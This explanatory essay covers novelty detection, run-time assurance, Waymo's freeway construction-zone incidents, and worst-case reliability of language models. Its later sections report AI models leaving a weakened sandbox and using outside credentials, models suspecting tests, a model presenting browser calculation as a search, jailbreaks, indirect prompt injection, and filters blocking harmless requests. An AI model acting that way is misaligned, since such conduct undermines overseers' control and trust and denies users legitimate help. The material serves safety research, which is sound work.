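A detector that is nearly useless on single inputs can still reveal a change in a stream of them. The usual method, change-point detection, compares the most recent k inputs with the k before them and raises an alarm when the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Dietterich points out that the drawback is a lag of k steps between the change and its detection.

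Suppose the novel share rises from 1 to 10 percent. The letter-test detector flags 50.5 percent of inputs before the change and 54.5 percent after it. A test that compares a group of inputs from before the change with a group from after it needs about 3,300 inputs in each to detect this difference 95 percent of the time with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. By the time the second group is complete, about 330 novel cases have gone through. With the hypothetical detector in the table's last row, the flagged share rises from 1.9 to 10.4 percent, and groups of roughly 100 inputs are enough.

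An engineer who repeats the test all day needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms rare, and this lengthens the lag. Slow drift is even harder to detect because two neighbouring groups always look alike. Comparing new inputs with a fixed training sample avoids that problem.

Change detection suits a laboratory that processes thousands of specimens and can redo a week's work, but the system driving a self-driving truck has to judge a single input when the truck encounters a fallen tree.

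### A guaranteed detection rate

The thresholds so far came from tests with labelled examples of novel objects. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, showed how to guarantee a detection rate without such examples. Their method works with any anomaly detector and needs a clean sample of only known kinds and an unlabelled field sample in which a share α of the cases is novel.

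For a threshold s, let F₀(s) be the share of clean cases that score at or below s, and F_m(s) the same share for the field sample. Since the field sample is a mixture of known and novel cases,

F_m(s) = (1 − α) · F₀(s) + α · F_a(s)

where F_a(s) is the share of novel cases that score at or below s, which are the ones the detector would miss. Solving for it gives

F_a(s) = ( F_m(s) − (1 − α) · F₀(s) ) / α

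The engineer then picks the highest threshold at which this share is acceptable, say 5 percent, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

For example, suppose 10 percent of field cases are novel, and 95 percent of clean cases and 86.5 percent of field cases score below some threshold. Then F_a = (0.865 − 0.855)/0.1, or 10 percent. The detector misses one novel case in ten at that threshold, so the engineer has to lower it. A poor detector still meets the target, but it raises more false alarms.

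Dividing by α magnifies measurement errors when novel cases are rare. With α at 10 percent, an error of half a point in the measured 86.5 percent moves the estimate of F_a by 5 points. With α at 1 percent, the same error would move it by 50 points. The sample size that Liu and colleagues' theorem requires therefore grows as 1/α². If a detector is set to catch 95 percent of novel cases, guaranteeing with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 90 percent requires about 315,000 cases in each sample when a tenth of the field cases are novel, and about 35 million when one in a hundred is.

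In practice, far fewer cases can be enough. On simulated data with a target detection rate of 98 percent, the average rate with samples of 10,000 was 97.5 percent when 10 percent of the field cases were novel and 93.2 percent when 1 percent were. With samples of 100, which would contain about one novel case at the lower share, the average was 71 percent.

The engineer rarely knows α exactly. Using an upper bound preserves the guarantee, provided that novel cases tend to score higher than known ones, but it can cause many more false alarms. In the example above, using 20 percent instead of the true 10 would raise the estimated share of misses from 10 to 52.5 percent, so the threshold would have to be much lower. On six standard data sets, overstating α by one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

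The guarantee also assumes that future novel cases come from the same distribution as those in the field sample. This assumption is reasonable for a stream survey, where the same unlisted species keep turning up. Liu and colleagues note that it makes no sense against an opponent, who can invent new inputs. The guarantee also doesn't cover kinds of object that appear for the first time later, only those that are already in the data but that nobody has labelled.

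### When detection cannot be learned

Without a field sample, the detector can learn only from known cases. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when any algorithm could succeed under those conditions. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), defines detection as learnable over a family of situations if, as the number of known cases grows, a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector in every situation in the family.

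Fang and colleagues proved that detecting novel inputs is not learnable across all possible situations, because known and novel inputs can overlap. If some twigs look exactly like a known caddisfly larva, the best response to such an image depends on how common those twigs are, which cannot be learned from the known cases. Even without overlap, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

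Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the negative result to detectors of any form, even when the amount of data needed is allowed to vary from one situation to another. Any finite training set has gaps, and an image in a gap could show an unseen variety of a known insect or a new species. Both possibilities fit the training data, as in Zhao's argument about two worlds.

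Some assumptions make detection possible. Suppose every novel input lies more than a distance τ from every known one. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of some training case then never accepts a novel one, and its false alarms disappear as training cases fill the known region. Filling that region can take an enormous number of cases. If each input consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and τ is 0.1, the region contains 10 billion cells of width τ.

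The assumption about τ concerns objects that nobody has seen, so training data cannot confirm it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well partly because standard test collections have convenient properties of this sort.

### Run-time assurance

A system can be safe without recognising a new phenomenon if it can always switch to a safe fallback. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller runs the system most of the time. A monitor switches control between it and a simple controller that engineers can verify. Engineers now call this type of design run-time assurance.

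Engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the system to safety without breaking a limit. The monitor hands over control before the complex controller can leave that region. The safety proof assumes nothing about the complex controller, which could be a neural network with unknown faults.

If a truck is travelling at a steady 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) and its fallback is full braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs v²/2b = 62.5 metres to stop, where v is the speed and b the braking rate. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes take half a second to respond, the truck can travel another 15 metres before braking begins. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback when an obstacle is within 77.5 metres.

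This calculation depends on the position of the obstacle, the speed of the truck, the strength of the brakes and the delay in switching, and an error in any of them can invalidate it. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only half the assumed force, the truck would hit the obstacle at 64 kilometres an hour. In fog that limits the sensors to 60 metres, the truck would be too close to stop by the time the obstacle came into view. To keep its fallback available, it would have to slow to about 78 kilometres an hour before any obstacle came into view.

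The monitor can also check the wrong thing. For example, a monitor that checks only the distance to objects will not detect that an empty lane is closed. If the monitor uses the same cameras and recognition software as the main controller, it will miss the same things. The fallback may be dangerous too, since a truck that stops in a freeway lane while traffic is moving can cause a crash.

Near misses can pass unnoticed for a similar reason. Dietterich's example is a car that must stay 2 metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of its way, the car has kept its distance and logs no problem. Detecting the near miss would require calculating what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. He lists this as an open research topic and recommends counting anomalies and near misses, because they can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone gets hurt.

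### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in US cities and began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones six times, according to The Washington Times (2026). On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane.

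Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On November 5, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the November incidents happened despite the corrections made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in every market the same day and continued testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends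 all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo filed two recalls on November 19 and was still working on the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Engineers know that roads close for construction, but construction zones still caused failures at two different points. According to the June recall report, the cars either did not recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of it. In the second case, detection alone would not have helped. A recall in May had a similar cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, cars that detected a flooded lane on faster roads "may slow but not stop", so the fallback failed even though the monitoring worked.

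Waymo's average safety record is strong. Over 271 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the company estimates human drivers would have been, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found an 81 percent lower rate over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Jacobs' *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* adds that the human average in that study includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

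Both comparisons cover city streets, not freeways. Even if they had included freeways, they would not have reflected the closures, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closures. The average crash rate can be low while cars repeatedly enter places where road crews are at work.

Regulators and the company noticed the pattern, and in November they switched the system to a fallback by removing freeways from the conditions in which the cars may drive. Dietterich treats safety as a control problem with several layers, from the driving software up through the company to the government, and observes that today only the human layers detect and compensate for novelty. These layers are slow. Waymo decided on the June recall 58 days after the first April incident.

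### Asking for help as a policy

A system can also learn when to call on a person. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut considers a robot trained to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If a vase now stands there, the training data don't show whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Constant human supervision could resolve this but becomes impractical with many robots, so Plaut proposes agents that recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help.

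Plaut and his colleagues tried this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95 percent of the time. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand the rest of a level to a skilled mentor and compared rules for deciding when to do so.

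Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks for help when the probability of its preferred action falls below a threshold. Under the other, it decides at random at each step whether to ask, which works because an agent stuck at the wall keeps playing until it happens to ask. Plaut points out that this is safe only because pursuing the wrong goal does no harm in this game. Several standard novelty detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. He suspects that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors usually have to detect.

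Theoretical results are more encouraging when an agent can ask a mentor for help. Without help or further assumptions, it may have to choose between one action that leads to permanent reward and another that leads to permanent failure, with no way to tell them apart. Plaut and his colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can perform nearly as well as the mentor while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. They define regret as the mentor's expected reward minus the agent's, so an agent that steers into a ditch is compared with a mentor who stayed on the road.

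The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which practical detectors are far from doing. The method also relies on the agent asking for help honestly. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would hide its uncertainty, and he intends asking for help to be part of training, not a way to catch such an agent afterwards.

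A person may also take too long to answer, or nobody may be available. The agent needs a safe default, such as doing nothing, and a way to decide when to depart from it. In a second result by Plaut and a colleague, the agent acts only in situations close enough to its training conditions that a mistake would do little harm. It makes this zone larger the longer it expects to operate, and stops acting wherever the results are bad. Its average loss against the best possible policy shrinks towards zero, provided that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. This condition fails if one more step can turn a small loss into a disaster, as at a cliff edge.

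## General-purpose models, whose conditions of use cannot be listed

The developer of a large language model cannot list its conditions of use the way a taxi company can list the roads and weather in which its cars may drive. The model accepts any text, and when it works as an agent it can run programs, browse websites and send messages. The guarantees for classifiers, planners and controllers all start from a stated set, such as mixtures of known groups, a ball around an image or a range of blockage probabilities, but nobody has agreed on the set for a model like this.

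The set of all texts is unsuitable as the set of conditions for a worst-case guarantee, partly because it is too large. Some small research models use a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. A nurse and a poisoner can also send the same question about a lethal dose. If any help to the poisoner counts as a failure, a model that must avoid failure for every sender has to refuse the nurse too.

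A narrower set of conditions, such as last year's conversations, leaves out whatever people ask next, and their requests change as models become more capable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that language models tend to be less safe outside their training distribution. The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing verification methods to prove meaningful safety guarantees for such models.

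### A small rate and a large volume

People already query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). If one request in a million leads to a harmful answer, a model that handles a billion requests a day gives 1,000 harmful answers a day. Getting down to one a day would require a rate of one in a billion, and by the 3/n rule, establishing that rate would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

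Whether 1,000 failures a day is tolerable depends on what each one does. A thousand bad recipes would ruin some meals, but a single irreversible failure could be intolerable.

### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in 2018 that developers of powerful systems need assurance that these systems will never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. He argued that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough, because a failure could quickly cause irreversible damage.

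In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into the problem of judging a system's ordinary outputs well enough to train it and the problem of preventing catastrophes. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) makes a related distinction between low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and developers can aim for good average performance, and high-stakes settings, where they have to avoid worst-case failures. Regret bounds suit low-stakes settings, where a system can learn from its mistakes, but feedback comes too late after an irreversible failure.

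Christiano distinguishes benign failures, in which a system meets something new and simply performs badly, from malign failures, in which it stays competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures in the worst case. He wanted a model that never gives an output that a capable overseer would judge catastrophically bad, and he named three ways to achieve this.

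One approach is adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe. Any search will miss some. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find 24 failures and a thousand years would find 34, but the world is complex enough to produce others. He suggested making the adversary's job easier, for instance by letting it alter the model's internal computation as well as its input.

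Verification would prove that no catastrophic input exists. Proofs about large networks are very hard to compute, and they also require a formal definition of a catastrophic output. At first sight, the lack of that definition seemed more likely to rule the approach out than the difficulty of the computation.

Transparency means looking inside the model to see how it would behave in other conditions. Christiano hopes this can work because training makes a network competent only at computations that it exercises. A network that competently pursues a bad goal must therefore be using computations that also ran in training, where an inspector could find them. However, if developers repeatedly train away the failures they can see, they may be left with only the ones they can't see.

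He thought each route very difficult on its own but saw no convincing reason they must fail, and he expected them to work better together.

### Can a large model meet such a standard?

Critics object that worst-case demands either cannot be met or badly hurt performance. Zhao uses two worlds to show that no learner can predict well in every possible world, and Dietterich complained that preparing for the worst often produces a very poor solution.

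The usual reply is that "never unacceptable" is a weaker requirement than "always best". A model that meets Christiano's standard may still give mediocre answers in strange situations, and it needn't predict well in every world. Low regret is achievable against any sequence of events even though accurate prediction is not, and never deliberately harming people might be achievable in a similar way.

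The worst-case standard is always at least as hard to meet as the average-case one, because a model that is acceptable in every case is also acceptable on average. If refusing is always acceptable, a model that refuses every request meets the worst-case standard trivially. The hard part is to meet it while remaining useful. Sceptics argue that checking a model could take orders of magnitude more queries than training it, and that the ratio gets worse in complex environments. Their argument may not hold for a property that is easy to satisfy, if the useful task takes up most of the network's capacity and safety takes little.

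The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* helps to identify when a worst-case standard is needed. The frequency of failures matters when they arise by chance, but their rarity is no reassurance when an attacker or a misaligned AI chooses the action, because the chooser is looking for a bad one. A developer therefore needs to know both how often a model fails in ordinary use and how well it withstands someone trying to make it fail.

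### Estimating very rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied chance failures in transformer language models with one, two or four layers. They used eight ways of generating random input text, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a model would rank a chosen token as the most likely next one. They measured the true probabilities by running 4.3 billion random inputs, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to produce most of these events even once.

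Two of their methods search for inputs that make the token more likely and then apply importance sampling, the reweighting used for the runway detector.

Another method can estimate the probability that a model produces a given token without ever observing it do so. It runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records the activations, the internal numbers just before the output. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. This gives n² artificial activations, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the fraction of these that produce the token.

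Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and recombining activations still beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in recombination because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a failing input. For example, finding an input that a cryptographic hash function turns into a particular code is computationally infeasible, but estimating that code's probability is easy, because the codes behave like random numbers. Training a model to lower a recombination estimate could also reduce failures that no search has found, whereas training it to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training on the failing inputs that the search found.

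The ranking of methods is less settled than it looked. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the same methods without that adjustment. Importance sampling often failed to find any triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as nine successive one-in-ten events make a one-in-a-billion event. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. Recombination tends to estimate too high, so it beat their method when underestimates were penalized much more. Its overestimates may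 suit an audit for catastrophic failures, though they would also cause false alarms.

All of this concerns single tokens from very small models. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a particular token can block it. The failures that matter, however, involve long answers or a series of actions.

### From a small test to a large deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies full-sized commercial models. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Even when every query in a test gets a refusal, the elicitation probabilities show how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer.

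Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume, on the basis of extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, that for large n

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

The method estimates C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extrapolates. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. At 100,000 queries it is about 1.8, so the worst query should produce the harmful answer about 1.7 percent of the time.

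The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For the worst query, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value with 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000. Across all the sizes tested, 72 percent were that close. Some forecasts missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

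The forecast accounts only for growth in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but they note that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. The extrapolation also relies on a handful of extreme cases. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checks for related estimates, such as whether they stay stable when the threshold for an extreme case changes.

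Measuring elicitation probabilities takes many samples, and Angell and colleagues show how much a few samples can miss. They sent five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them, and had an automatic judge rate the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
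| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the last column are reliable only if the judge is very accurate. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63 percent of requests even for a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was well below that, at least on Olmo's answers.

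Angell and colleagues avoid drawing 10,000 samples by making an unsafe version of the model, adding a vector to its activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. An ordinary set of 500 samples has only a 5 percent chance of including such an event. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the others.

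More recent work extends these methods to agents. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) trains a copy of an agentic model towards the failure without needing an example of it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead changes the model under test, fine-tuning it so that forecasts from a small set of tasks match its risk on a larger set. The paper also warns that methods which induce failures may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

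### Rehearsing a release on past conversations

A developer can also draw its test requests from the conversations of existing users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this. The researchers took past conversations, removed the old model's last answer, had the unreleased model write a new one, and counted the answers that an automatic grader marked as misbehaviour. After release, they compared the predicted rates with the real ones.

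For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same types. It did less well against a forecast that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast on 11 of 20 types but was no better on average, partly because many rates had barely changed.

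Williams and colleagues' *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts of how often behaviors would occur after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2. The paper attributes most of its large errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. With a perfect simulation, the change in what users asked would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

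The rehearsal also reduces the shift between testing and use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, close to its 5.4 percent for real ones, but it classified almost all conventional evaluations as tests.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would happen nearly 5,000 times a day.

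### What adversarial training and filters achieve

Chance failures are only part of the risk, because some users deliberately try to make a model fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack programs can both consistently bypass the safeguards of leading AI systems, and cites a study that found more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 commercial systems. It calls adversarial training a "standard but flawed" defence. Developers have nevertheless greatly increased the effort an attack takes.

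Filters around a general-purpose model can handle some of the conditions that its developers cannot list in advance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which classifiers that take little compute screen every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more, which judges each answer in the context of the whole exchange. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give, though this does not rule out attacks that worked on some of the questions. The filters refused 0.05 percent of real traffic, which would be 500,000 refusals a day at a billion daily requests.

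The trade-off between protection and usefulness also applies to general-purpose models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but said that its filters would still block some harmless requests as a margin of safety. Two months later, it recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 and considered the protection just as strong, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

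Agents also face indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The testing company Gray Swan tried 15 such attacks on a range of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the probability of compromise ranged from 2.3 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even if each hostile page had only an independent 2.3 percent chance of success, an agent that read 100 of them would have about a 90 percent chance of being compromised at least once.

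Agents also break limits without an attacker. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine the model, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks were impossible without leaving the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to tests.

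Developers have no proof available, so they argue from accumulated evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims about the company's models and safeguards. It judges severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed to be "very unlikely", and lists ways this judgement could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations have made the company less certain.

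*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, assumes that machine-learning systems are exploitable by default. Many plans for aligning a powerful model use other models to help train or check it, and FAR.AI recommends designing these plans to work even when those other models have exploitable faults. Run-time assurance likewise allows for faults in a complex controller.
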